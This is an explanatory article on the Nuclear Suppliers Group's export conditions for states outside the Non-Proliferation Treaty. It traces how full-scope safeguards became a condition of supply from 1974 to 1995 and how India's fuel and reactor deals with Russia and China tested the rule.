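# Nuclear Suppliers Group conditions on exports to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the 2008 waiver for India

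## What is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and which states are outside the treaty?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of 48 governments whose countries supply nuclear material, equipment and technology. Its members agree by consensus on guidelines for nuclear exports, and each applies them through its own law. The guidelines are most restrictive for a few states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), mainly India, Pakistan and Israel. Under the treaty, in force since 1970, most states renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Since 1992, NSG members have made new supply to states outside the treaty conditional on inspection of all their nuclear material, but India has been exempt since 2008.

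### From reactor fuel to weapon material

A nuclear weapon needs a core of fissile material, which in practice means plutonium or uranium highly enriched in the isotope uranium-235. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, while weapon designers want about 90 per cent. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can need little change to make weapon material, because the machines are the same and only their arrangement and running time differ.

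Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, and while the reactor runs, some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel and chemically separates the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel or a bomb. In *Finally a functional regime*, a history of the NSG drawn largely from British archives, Stewart (2025) describes reprocessing and enrichment as the two pathways to the material for a weapon. The plutonium route is shorter with a reactor that uses heavy water (water in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium), because such a reactor can run on natural uranium and its owner doesn't need an enrichment plant.

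All ordinary uranium-fuelled reactors make plutonium, but an exporter can attach conditions to the sale of one. The usual condition is safeguards, which are accounting, monitoring and inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. If a government takes the material, safeguards make it likely that others will find out, but they do not physically stop the government.

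### What the treaty exchanges

The NPT sets different duties for nuclear-weapon states and non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states undertake not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*). Non-nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civil nuclear energy, and suppliers can trade with them knowing that the material will be subject to inspection.

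The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (English text printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR, 1969). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had done so. India exploded its first device in May 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, however many weapons it builds. It would have to give up its arsenal and open everything to inspection. Changing the date would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states could block. Pakistan, which tested in 1998, is in the same position. Israel has never acknowledged having nuclear weapons, but it too could join only by renouncing them.

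The NSG's account of its own history, which the IAEA circulated in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), therefore attributes the tests of May 1998 to "two non-nuclear weapons states", meaning India and Pakistan. Because they are classed this way, every rule on exports to non-nuclear-weapon states applies to them in full.

### Article III.2 and the Zangger Committee

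Under Article III.2 of the treaty, each party undertakes not to provide nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless the material is subject to "the safeguards required by this Article". The treaty does not define especially designed equipment or specify how much of a buyer's nuclear material the safeguards must cover when the buyer is not a party. Article III elsewhere requires non-nuclear-weapon states that join to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, so a strict reader could apply the same requirement to every buyer. A more lenient reader could limit it to the exported material and any material produced with the exported equipment.

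Fifteen supplier states, some of them already parties and others expecting to join, worked on both points at informal meetings in Vienna between 1971 and 1974. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, took the chair, and the group became the Zangger Committee. It took the lenient view. In its working paper of March 2026, which the NPT Briefing Book's *Export Controls* (2026) reprints, the committee still sets three conditions for a sale to a non-party:

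- The buyer may not divert to nuclear explosives the material supplied, or any material produced, processed or used in the facility that the export is for.
- That material, and any equipment supplied, must be under safeguards through an agreement with the IAEA.
- The buyer may not re-export any of it to another non-party unless that state accepts safeguards on the re-exported item.

The conditions apply to a "trigger list" of items whose export triggers safeguards, from uranium and plutonium to reactors and plants for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water production. None of the three conditions covers what the buyer builds for itself, and the committee seems to have been comfortable with this. When the Zangger Committee (2000) quoted Article III.2 in an earlier paper, it explained the required safeguards in brackets as "IAEA safeguards", without mentioning their scope. Thirteen years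 after the NSG adopted full-scope safeguards, the Zangger Committee (2005) was discussing them as one of several possible amendments. The 2026 paper has the same three conditions. For a non-party, then, the suppliers' reading of Article III.2 has continued to require safeguards only on the exported item, and the stricter condition of full-scope safeguards came from the NSG.

The committee also set a legal pattern that the NSG later followed. Its members decided that their "understandings" would not be legally binding. Each government accepted them in an exchange of notes, declaring that it would implement them through its own export law. Most members then wrote identical letters to the IAEA, which published the text on 3 September 1974. The committee now has 39 members, all parties to the NPT.

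### What inspectors see

Suppose a country outside the treaty has two reactors. It bought one abroad under the Zangger conditions. Its own engineers built the other without imports and fuel it with uranium from a domestic mine. The kind of safeguards the country has accepted determines what inspectors can see.

| | Item-specific safeguards | Full-scope safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Imported reactor and its fuel | Inspectors check the fuel going in and coming out | Inspectors check the fuel going in and coming out |
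| Plutonium in the imported reactor's spent fuel | Inspectors follow it, including through a reprocessing plant | Inspectors follow it, including through a reprocessing plant |
| Home-built reactor and its fuel | No access and no figures | Inspectors check the fuel going in and coming out |
| Plutonium from the home-built reactor | No access and no figures | Inspectors follow it, including through a reprocessing plant |
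| Another home-built reactor, finished next year | No access and no figures | The country must declare it and admit inspectors |

Under item-specific safeguards, inspectors' findings cover only the safeguarded facility and are not evidence about the country as a whole. Inspectors may correctly report that nothing is missing from an imported reactor while the government, without breaking any safeguards agreement, makes bombs with plutonium from another, unsafeguarded reactor.

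Full-scope safeguards allow a finding about the whole country, but inspectors start from what the government declares, which may be incomplete. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapon programme before 1991 while it was a party to the treaty. The IAEA has since strengthened its methods for finding undeclared activities, but its inspectors still start from a declared inventory.

Full-scope safeguards would in effect require a state that already has nuclear weapons, such as India, to disarm. The NSG's formula covers "all current and future nuclear activities", and no government can place its warhead material under inspections designed to show that it has none. Item-specific safeguards would require India only to keep foreign supplies out of its weapon programme.

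### India's test and the London meetings

The plutonium in India's first nuclear device came from CIRUS, a research reactor near Bombay that had no safeguards of either kind. Canada supplied the reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. According to Stewart, the reactor went without safeguards partly because the two governments had agreed the transfer before the IAEA existed. When India sought a power reactor soon afterwards, the United States called the first meeting of Western suppliers to coordinate their policy on safeguards. France insisted on judging exports case by case, and the meeting produced no common system.

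On 18 May 1974 India exploded a device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, using about six kilograms of plutonium from CIRUS. The government described the test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work on the device, conceded in 1997 that it was a bomb. India had never signed the NPT, so the test did not violate it, but the suppliers disagreed about whether India had broken its commitments to them. Canada held that the test violated a 1971 understanding between the two countries and froze its help with two reactors under construction. The United States concluded that India had violated no agreement, and in June it went ahead with a shipment of enriched uranium for the power station at Tarapur.

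If the Zangger conditions had applied to CIRUS, inspectors would have monitored its plutonium and India would have had to promise not to use it in any explosive. Taken alone, the test supports safeguards on every export more clearly than it supports full-scope safeguards. The case for full-scope safeguards is that engineers who have run an imported reactor are better able to build the next one themselves. The Zangger list covers material and equipment but not technology. The NSG's later list covers all three, according to an earlier edition of the group's history, the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2000).

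The idea of a new suppliers' meeting came out of a discussion between Henry Kissinger, then US Secretary of State, and his policy planning staff on 31 July 1974. Charles Van Doren, a US official, told the British that the Zangger Committee, which was just finishing its list, was unsuitable because it had tied its work to the NPT. France, an important exporter outside the treaty, would not accept anything associated with the treaty. To make agreement more likely, the United States invited only Britain, France, West Germany, Canada, Japan and the Soviet Union at first. France made clear at the outset that it would not agree to create institutions around whatever the seven countries decided.

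The seven suppliers first met in London in 1975, so the group was known for a time as the London Club. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, from the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, dates the first meeting to November, but Stewart found British papers written ahead of a third meeting that September, so an earlier date seems more likely. The seven settled most of their text quickly. A buyer's government would have to protect material and plants against theft, accept limits on passing items on, and promise not to use the supplies for any nuclear explosion. Suppliers would exercise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The seven could not agree on whether safeguards had to cover the buyer's whole nuclear programme, so they left that out. Fifteen governments had endorsed the guidelines by the time the IAEA published them in February 1978.

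### How the group works

The NSG has no treaty, secretariat or general budget. Members meet once a year in a plenary, whose chair usually changes annually, and a Consultative Group works on the guidelines between plenaries. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes the papers and keeps the official record, the United States runs the system for sharing information, and Germany hosts the website. Some of this informality probably goes back to what France refused in the 1970s.

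The group has two sets of guidelines, each with its own control list. Part 1 covers the trigger list, which, like the Zangger Committee's, contains items made especially for nuclear use: reactors, fuel, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and the technology that goes with them. Part 2, which members added in 1992, covers dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses but could also make a major contribution to a weapon programme or to nuclear plants outside safeguards. For example, many electrically driven machines, including lifts, contain frequency inverters, and certain high-frequency models can drive the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Britain noticed Pakistan trying to buy inverters as early as 1976, when no supplier group controlled them.

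According to the history that the IAEA circulated in 2026, the guidelines are not legally binding, and members commit to applying them through national legislation. A company that wants to export a reactor component applies for a licence from its own government, which alone decides whether to grant it. The group has no mechanism for limiting supply and, as NTI notes, no formal mechanism for enforcing compliance.

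Because the group decides by consensus, any one of its 48 members can keep a new member out or block a change to the guidelines, whether the change would tighten or relax them, but it cannot block another member's shipment. A government that interprets the guidelines loosely can license a sale and defend its interpretation at the next meeting. The other members may object and share what they know, but they have no penalty to impose as a group. Compliance therefore depends on each supplier's own law and on what it thinks the others will tolerate.

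States outside the group have long complained that it sets rules for them without their participation. In 1981, British officials took a proposal on centrifuge parts to the Zangger Committee instead, partly because that committee drew its authority from commitments its members had made under the NPT, so developing countries were less likely to attack it as a club of nuclear haves against have-nots. The NSG acknowledges the complaint in its own history and answers that its members are only fulfilling their obligations as suppliers and that controls make peaceful trade easier. It also points out that most members are themselves large importers of nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as any other importer.

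In both the 2000 and 2026 editions, the group reported that its members had refused few NPT parties anything on the lists, and that almost all refusals had concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. Neither edition gives figures, so outsiders largely have to take this on trust. The pattern is what the rules would lead one to expect, since nearly all other buyers have already accepted full-scope safeguards by joining the treaty.

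## How did full-scope safeguards become the condition of supply?

### France's refusal and the 1978 guidelines

Most of the seven London suppliers were reluctant to leave full-scope safeguards out of their guidelines. Canada, Britain and the United States had made this condition of supply a main aim of the talks. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials counted four governments in favour and two more that would agree if France did, according to their papers, which Stewart examined. The fourth supporter was probably the Soviet Union, which later publicly supported the condition. The two that would agree if France did would then be West Germany and Japan.

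French officials thought it discriminatory to link exports to the NPT, which France had not joined. Requiring every buyer to accept the same inspections as a treaty member would have created that link indirectly. The officials also opposed a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western governments restricted strategic exports to communist countries. They were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win an order by asking for weaker assurances. They pointed out that even this departed from the doctrine of Charles de Gaulle, the former president who had insisted on France's independence.

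In *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993), Strulak, a Polish ambassador who attended the London meetings and chaired the group in 1992, attributed the deadlock to some suppliers' reluctance to lose sales by accepting stricter terms. Their customers then included Brazil, Argentina, South Africa and Spain, all outside the treaty. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists some of the orders in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 Should Be Selectively Modified* (1981). In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil at least two power plants and enrichment and reprocessing technology. France won a contract for two reactors in South Africa in 1976. It had also agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but cancelled the sale in 1977 after American pressure. French and German firms also took six reactor orders in Iran, but a full-scope condition would have made no difference there because Iran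 belonged to the treaty.

The commercial explanation fits West Germany better than France. West Germany joined the treaty in 1975 and did not object to it in principle, yet it did not adopt the condition until 1990, and meanwhile sold a reactor to Argentina. France had both a commercial motive and an objection in principle, and British papers can hardly show which mattered more.

In August 1975 British officials looked for a way round the French objection by exploring a "contamination" rule, under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. A country that put imported fuel through its own reprocessing plant would then have to open that plant to inspectors. According to a letter that Stewart quotes, they hoped France might find the rule almost as unattractive as full-scope safeguards and settle for a compromise in which only buyers of sensitive equipment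 and technology had to accept inspection of everything. Around 28 November France accepted a text that had no full-scope condition at all.

The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) contains the rules the suppliers agreed on. Under paragraph 4, suppliers should transfer trigger list items "only when covered by IAEA safeguards", which meant item-specific safeguards. Paragraph 6 went further for enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water plants. If the buyer started up another plant of the same type within an agreed period of at least 20 years, suppliers would conclusively presume that the new plant used the imported technology, and the buyer had to accept safeguards on it. A country that bought a reactor, however, could still build others and keep inspectors out of them.

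Paragraph 5 left open whether to require full-scope safeguards. Suppliers undertook to reconsider their common safeguards requirements "whenever appropriate", but any change would need unanimous consent. Four communist governments wrote separately to the IAEA to say they wanted stricter requirements. Poland and Czechoslovakia declared that they would supply only countries whose entire nuclear activity was under safeguards. East Germany promised to advocate such a rule and the Soviet Union promised to keep seeking agreement on it, so both could still sell on the weaker terms in the meantime.

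The suppliers stopped meeting after September 1977, so they reconsidered nothing for more than 13 years. President Jimmy Carter, who had taken office that January, cared more about stopping reprocessing than extending safeguards, and his administration moved the discussion into a separate international study of the nuclear fuel cycle. Joseph Nye, the official responsible for non-proliferation, later told Stewart that this had in effect shelved the full-scope question. France opposed further meetings, arguing that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. According to Strulak, some governments tried to reopen the question in the mid-1980s and failed.

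### The US Act of 1978

The US Congress imposed the condition on American exporters without waiting for the group. Its *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978* became law on 10 March, a few weeks after the IAEA published the guidelines, and added section 128 to the Atomic Energy Act. Under that section, the United States could export reactors, nuclear material or sensitive nuclear technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if that state had IAEA safeguards on "all peaceful nuclear activities" at the time of the export.

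The Act gave buyers time to comply. The condition applied to export applications filed from September 1979, 18 months after the Act, and to earlier applications if the first shipment would leave in March 1980 or later, at least 24 months after the Act. Because buyers had to meet the condition at the time of each export, it also covered shipments under agreements that the United States had signed years before. The Act required the same condition in all new cooperation agreements and directed the president to try to renegotiate the old ones.

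The president could waive the condition if refusing an export would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger national security. The first licence for such a country had to go to Congress for 60 days of continuous session, and the two houses could block it by resolution. If they did not, the condition lapsed for that country, subject to a new review every 12 months. A separate section ended exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device after the Act took effect, so India's 1974 test did not trigger it. The full-scope condition is still in the U.S. Code's *Additional export criterion and procedures*, so an NSG decision alone could not reopen American nuclear trade with India.

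Canada, Australia and Sweden had already required full-scope safeguards on their own when the United States did so in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. The United States had more business to lose, because it sold both reactors and enrichment. Three years later the General Accounting Office (GAO) tried to measure the Act's effect on American exports. American firms had supplied 86 per cent of the reactor capacity exported to non-communist countries between 1970 and 1973, 45 per cent from 1974 to 1977 and 39 per cent from 1978 to 1980. Most of the fall came before the Act. In 1974 the United States had stopped taking new orders for enrichment, which made customers doubt its reliability, and French and German competitors were growing, some using technology licensed from American companies. Foreign customers ordered only 12 reactors in the three years after the Act, four of them from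 American firms, so a single contract could shift the share by several points. GAO concluded that it could not isolate the effect of the Act.

Industry officials gave GAO one clear example of a lost sale. Combustion Engineering, an American manufacturer, was apparently a leading candidate for a contract worth about $60 million to make the reactor vessel and other parts for a plant that a German firm was building in Argentina. Argentina had not accepted full-scope safeguards, and while Washington and Buenos Aires discussed ways around the problem, the work went to a German company. Argentina got its components without the United States securing any additional inspection.

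The US Department of Commerce suspected that Argentina had chosen a heavy water reactor, which runs on natural uranium, to avoid depending on a foreign supplier for enriched fuel. If so, doubts about American policy had pushed a state outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty towards the type of reactor that gives a shorter route to plutonium. But Argentina had plenty of its own uranium and already favoured heavy water reactors, so it might well have chosen one anyway.

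Foreign governments complained that the United States was unilaterally changing the terms of existing agreements. India held that withholding fuel from its Tarapur power station would violate its 1963 agreement with the United States. West Germany and Japan, which already had full-scope safeguards as treaty members, objected mainly to American control over reprocessing. French officials argued that refusing technology might lead countries to develop their own.

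Spain had moved towards opening all its nuclear activities to inspection, and 12 more countries, including Egypt, Turkey and Indonesia, had ratified the NPT. GAO did not credit the Act with any of this, and it found no apparent effect on the most worrying countries. Pakistan, for example, would not accept full-scope safeguards until India did. The Department of Commerce expected American exporters to keep losing orders unless other suppliers adopted the same principles. The United States therefore had both commercial and security reasons to want a common rule.

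### Why the remaining European suppliers changed position

Strulak gives the years in which eight suppliers individually adopted the condition. The evidence for another four comes from notes in a British Foreign Office file, *Page 4 from FCO 177-96*, written sometime between the group's meetings of March 1991 and April 1992.

| Year | Suppliers that adopted the condition by themselves |
|---|---|
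| 1976 | Canada |
| 1977 | Australia, Sweden |
| 1978 | United States, Poland, Czechoslovakia |
| 1989 | Japan |
| 1990 | Germany |
| By early 1992 | Britain, France, Belgium, Switzerland |

Britain had wanted a common rule since 1975 but was among the last to bind itself. Worry about competition would explain this, because a government that adopts the condition alone may lose orders to a rival, whereas a common rule affects all suppliers equally. No other major supplier followed the American example for 11 years after 1978, so that example alone cannot explain why the others adopted the condition when they did.

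Treaty members were pressing for full-scope safeguards before the news from Iraq. At the 1990 NPT review conference, the safeguards committee called on suppliers to require them from every non-nuclear-weapon state. The end of the Cold War also made the group's work easier, though Strulak, who had seen both periods, did not think East–West rivalry had been the obstacle. Governments from both blocs had tried to revive the group in the 1980s.

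Stewart considers the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapon programme the main reason the group met again, in The Hague in March 1991. The chronology suggests that Iraq sped up a change already under way. Germany had made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1990, and according to Strulak, suppliers were already moving towards tighter controls on dual-use goods at the end of that year. The inspectors who uncovered the full extent of Iraq's programme started work there only in May 1991, two months after the Hague meeting.

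The Iraqi case was also an odd argument for requiring full-scope safeguards, because Iraq belonged to the NPT and already had them. Every supplier could have sold it a reactor under the new condition. Iraq's buyers had exploited the lack of common controls on dual-use goods and the inspectors' reliance on what a government declared. The case helped the requirement politically, because governments that had just learned how much their companies had sold to Iraq could hardly defend weak terms for anyone else.

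France removed the last obstacle. By March 1991 it had told other governments that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply and was reviewing its position on the NPT. Later that year it announced that it would join the treaty, and it did so in August 1992. According to Stewart, France changed its position because de Gaulle's objection made less sense after the Cold War and had begun to damage the country's credibility at a time when Paris wanted to launch its own disarmament initiatives, including in the Middle East. Once every member of the group had joined the treaty or was about to, a full-scope condition could not interfere with trade between members and would require changes only from outsiders.

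The 26 governments that met in The Hague decided to draw up controls on dual-use goods and to look for new members. Moscow's representative in Vienna had suggested beforehand that the group admit large customers such as India, but his government did not insist. As a member, India could have vetoed the full-scope safeguards condition that followed.

### The Warsaw statement, clause by clause

The group, by then 27 governments, met in Warsaw from 31 March to 3 April 1992 with Strulak as chair. The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) contains the group's decision. Members wrote it into paragraph 4 of the guidelines at Lucerne a year later, replacing the 1978 sentence. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (2000) has the whole paragraph, in five parts, and is the easiest place to compare the wording.

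Under clause (a), a non-nuclear-weapon state can receive trigger list items only once it has "brought into force", not just signed, a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all the nuclear material in its "current and future peaceful nuclear activities". The clause covers facilities, equipment, components, material and technology. It does not require NPT membership, since a country could bring a full-scope agreement with the IAEA into force without joining the treaty.

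Suppliers did not accept that a state with nuclear weapons could comply by opening its power stations to inspection and declaring everything else military, although the word "peaceful" might suggest this. In practice, only states that have given up nuclear weapons have agreements that satisfy the clause. India still needed a waiver when it later divided its facilities into civil and military. The rule became paragraph 4(a) almost unchanged.

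Clause (b) allows supply to a country without full-scope safeguards in "exceptional cases", when the supplier deems the transfer essential for the safe operation of an existing facility and that facility is under safeguards. This excludes new reactors. The supplier decides whether a transfer is essential. It should inform the other members if it intends to authorise or refuse the transfer and consult them "if appropriate", but it does not need their consent. A replacement for a cracked pressure tube would clearly qualify. It is less clear whether fuel does, because a reactor that runs out of it can shut down safely, and suppliers later disagreed about this at Tarapur. Paragraph 4(b) has the same wording.

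Clause (c) exempts "existing agreements and contracts" from the condition, though members stressed the importance of bringing all supplies into line with it. This was more lenient than the American Act, which applied to old agreements once the grace period ended. An agreement between two governments can cover much more than a contract for one reactor, so one made before April 1992 might exempt sales that companies negotiated years later.

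When members amended the guidelines, they included an exemption in paragraph 4(c) for agreements or contracts "drawn up on or prior to April 3, 1992", wording that does not clearly require signature or entry into force. For a government that adopts the guidelines later, the cut-off is the date it adopts them. An exporter still outside the group could therefore conclude deals with states outside the treaty up to the day it joined and honour them afterwards. Paragraph 4(d) keeps the 1978 standard for all these exempt supplies, so the exported items must still be under safeguards. It also commits suppliers to "strive for the earliest possible implementation" of the full-scope condition.

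Clause (d), now paragraph 4(e), lets each government add its own requirements. The common rule is therefore a minimum, and countries with stricter laws did not have to relax them. The statement ended with an appeal to every other exporting state to adopt the same policy.

A state outside the treaty could still have obtained goods through a third country with laxer rules. The members promised in Lucerne to counteract such indirect supply, and by 2000 the guidelines addressed it. If a buyer's government does not require full-scope safeguards from its customers, the original supplier must keep a right of consent over any re-export.

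British officials were pleased with the result. Most members had already announced some form of the condition, but the terms varied and the officials thought governments had applied it unevenly. In a note after the Warsaw meeting, which Stewart quotes, they called the agreement "a valuable common, and reasonably high, standard for future supply" and considered it particularly important that the commitment was public. Like the rest of the guidelines, it was not legally binding. The members also did not manage to go beyond "restraint" on sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology.

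### The 1995 endorsement

The parties to the NPT met in New York from 17 April to 12 May 1995 to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a limited time. A working paper at the conference proposed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. The NPT Review and Extension Conference's *Report of Main Committee II* (1995) lists 37 sponsors of the paper, including France, Germany, Canada and Japan. Indonesia, Malaysia, Nigeria, Peru and Sri Lanka, which were not significant exporters of reactors, also sponsored it, as did Argentina and South Africa, which were both still refusing full-scope safeguards in 1981.

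The committee's report of 5 May put the word "full-scope" in square brackets in a sentence about conditions of supply, usually a sign that delegates have not agreed on the wording. On 11 May, according to NTI, the conference adopted a decision called Principles and Objectives for Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament. Paragraph 12, which the United Nations (1995) had circulated in draft, makes full-scope safeguards "a necessary precondition" of new supply arrangements with non-nuclear-weapon states.

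The paragraph differs from the Warsaw statement in several ways. It also calls for the buyer to make an internationally binding commitment not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a state could not argue that it complied while keeping its bombs in a separate military programme. It has no safety exception. It applies to treaty members in general, including China, which had joined the NPT in 1992 but was not yet in the NSG. It repeats the language of Article III.2 on nuclear material and "especially designed or prepared" equipment, but omits technology. In 1974 the Zangger Committee had read that article as requiring safeguards only on the exported item. In 1995 the parties gave the stricter reading support it had lacked, though they did not formally overrule the committee.

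Treaty members could regard the paragraph as a promise because of what they had given up. A country such as Indonesia had accepted the treaty's terms in return for access to peaceful technology. If a non-party could buy the same reactor and admit inspectors only to that reactor, it would get the technology without accepting those terms. Members that had abandoned a weapon option had the most reason to object. For neighbours of the non-parties, the more direct interest was their own security. The committee's report noted that "unsafeguarded ambiguous nuclear activities" outside the treaty made members feel more threatened, and foreign supplies might add to those activities.

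The timing strengthened their claim. The conference adopted the principles together with the decision to extend the treaty indefinitely, although the review of how the treaty had worked ended in failure, as the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, noted. By accepting an indefinite extension instead of a temporary one, the non-nuclear-weapon states permanently gave up the leverage of asking, at each renewal, whether the nuclear-weapon states had kept their commitments. The principles were part of what they received in return.

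The promise was legally weak. Paragraph 12 says what supply arrangements "should" require, and it is part of a political decision that did not amend the treaty. The detailed rule remained in the NSG's guidelines, which the group's members could change by consensus. Most of the states that had relied on the promise in New York were not members.

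## Did the condition change what non-parties did?

### Fuel for the Tarapur reactors

India never accepted full-scope safeguards. The suppliers' terms still affected it, especially at Tarapur, a power station on the coast north of Bombay. Its two American-built 160-megawatt reactors run on enriched uranium, and India could not make enough of it to fuel them. Both reactors were under safeguards, but the suppliers that stopped fuelling them objected to the rest of India's programme, which was not open to inspection.

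American deliveries ended in 1980, when the grace period in the 1978 Act ran out. Moody (1997), in *The Indian-Russian Light Water Reactor Deal*, found that India still regarded this as a broken contract and wanted firmer guarantees from its next suppliers. France then sold India fuel until 1991, when it too began to require full-scope safeguards. After that, India had no supplier until it reached an agreement with China in 1995, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. China could sell because it had not joined the NSG, but it refused to continue after India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998.

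India turned next to Russia, a member of the group. In March 1992, President Boris Yeltsin had decreed full-scope safeguards a condition of export, without exceptions. In May 2000, soon after Vladimir Putin's inauguration, Russia amended the decree to include the NSG's safety exception. That August, a fuel plant in the Moscow region agreed to supply India with about 58 tonnes of uranium dioxide pellets, and deliveries began in February 2001.

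Russia defended the shipment by saying that the reactors needed the fuel for their "safe operation", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ships Nuclear Fuel to India*. The exception leaves that judgement to the supplier, so other members could not easily refute it from the text, though they could answer that a reactor without fuel can be shut down. Russia could reply that operators short of fuel may leave old fuel in the core too long, until its metal casing fails and radioactive material leaks into the cooling water. Both arguments are sound, but they differ on whether the reactor has to keep running, which the guidelines do not settle.

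Most of the group took the stricter view. In a US State Department statement, *U.S. Deeply Regrets Russian Shipment of Uranium Fuel to India*, Reeker (2001) called the shipment a violation. He said the "overwhelming majority" of the 39 members had expressed strong concerns about it at a meeting in December 2000. According to SIPRI, only Belarus did not join the criticism. Reeker overstated the rule by describing Russia's commitment as a ban on nuclear cooperation with any country that lacked comprehensive safeguards, and he did not mention the safety exception.

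The United States asked Russia to cancel the supply, and Russia refused. Its atomic energy minister, Yevgeny Adamov, had already hinted in public that Russia might leave the Nuclear Suppliers Group if the group kept obstructing Russian trade.

Russia invoked the exception again in March 2006 to supply India with nuclear fuel. India's *Response of Official Spokesperson of the Ministry of External Affairs to questions* (2006) states that India had first asked the United States, but American law did not allow the sale. When a journalist asked whether Russia could act unilaterally, an Indian official answered that it had notified the group and named the clause, according to a transcript from the Indian Embassy in Washington. He evidently considered that sufficient. But according to the Indian magazine Frontline, a spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's atomic energy agency, said that the supply violated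 the guidelines but that safety considerations had motivated it.

Over a quarter of a century, Tarapur twice lost its fuel supplier because of the condition, and India came no closer to accepting it. India concluded that it should hold more fuel. SIPRI reports that the government planned a substantial reserve for any new imported reactor, so that another interruption would do less harm. Such a reserve also makes a government less vulnerable to the next supplier's conditions.

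### Kudankulam and the exemption for old agreements

Russia's larger sale to India relied on grandfathering, the exemption for agreements made before April 1992. On 20 November 1988 the Soviet and Indian leaders, Mikhail Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi, signed an agreement for two 1,000-megawatt reactors at Kudankulam, in the southern state of Tamil Nadu. The Soviet Union had first offered a reactor in 1979, and safeguards were one of the main obstacles. In June 1987 India signalled that it would accept if Moscow dropped safeguards altogether and guaranteed the fuel. A month later the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission said that India would not import reactors if it had to accept full-scope safeguards. The two sides eventually agreed that inspections would cover only the station and its fuel.

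The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and India seems to have dropped the plan for a time. When Russia revived it, the full-scope condition was in force. The Russian government passed a resolution in May 1996 that exempted all nuclear contracts signed before 1992. The two countries renewed the deal on 21 June 1998, a month after India's nuclear tests. Bellona (1998), a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the US State Department objected the same day, saying the sale was inconsistent with Russia's NSG obligations. Russia answered that the deal was older than the rule.

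Some critics said there had been nothing to exempt. In another article, the Arms Control Association wrote that Moscow and Delhi had reached only an understanding in 1988, with no official agreement signed and no money paid. This is hard to reconcile with the signing in November or with the IAEA's *Agreement of 27 September 1988* (1989), under which India accepted safeguards in connection with the supply of a Soviet power station. The association may have meant a commercial contract, which the two sides had still not concluded when Adamov was minister. But the guidelines exempt agreements as well as contracts, so Russia did not need a contract to qualify.

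A better objection is that the deal between Russia and India had changed since 1988. Russia's atomic energy ministry conceded that the technology was newer than what Moscow had promised then. The Soviet Union was originally going to build the whole station, but by 1997 India expected to build it with Russian equipment. The original terms also required spent fuel to go back to the Soviet Union, while the later terms let India keep it, and the plutonium in it, under safeguards. If the parties can rewrite an exempt agreement this freely, the exemption has hardly any limit. Members had also promised to move exempt supplies towards full-scope safeguards as early as possible, and Moody thought Russia was pushing against the intent of the rule even if it kept to the letter.

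The reactors probably made little difference to India's weapon programme. The United States objected mainly to the plutonium in their spent fuel, but Moody pointed out that India did not need it because its uninspected heavy water reactors already produced more than enough. They did damage the rule, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) describes Russia's exports to India, and later China's to Pakistan, as tests of the group's credibility.

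The same record contains the best evidence that the condition restrained suppliers. Russia's nuclear industry had almost no orders at home in the 1990s, and exports to India helped it survive. Russia wanted to sell India many more reactors, but before 2008 it sold only the two it could present as part of an earlier deal. In 2000–01 it reportedly proposed making India an associate member of the NSG and received "a very negative response". In November 2003 it offered to moor floating power stations off the Indian coast, run them with Russian crews, and sell India only the electricity. In April 2006 the head of Rosatom discussed building at least four more reactors at Kudankulam, but only if the NSG's rules changed to permit them. Russia would not have made these proposals if it had thought it could ignore the condition.

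### What refusal cost India

Since India would not meet the condition, it had to rely largely on reactors its own engineers built. Canada had withdrawn after the 1974 test, but India had the Canadian design for heavy water reactors. By the end of 1996 it had eight such reactors. Together with the two at Tarapur, they produced 1,695 megawatts, while the government's target for 2000 had been 10,000. That year it settled for 3,200 megawatts by 2004.

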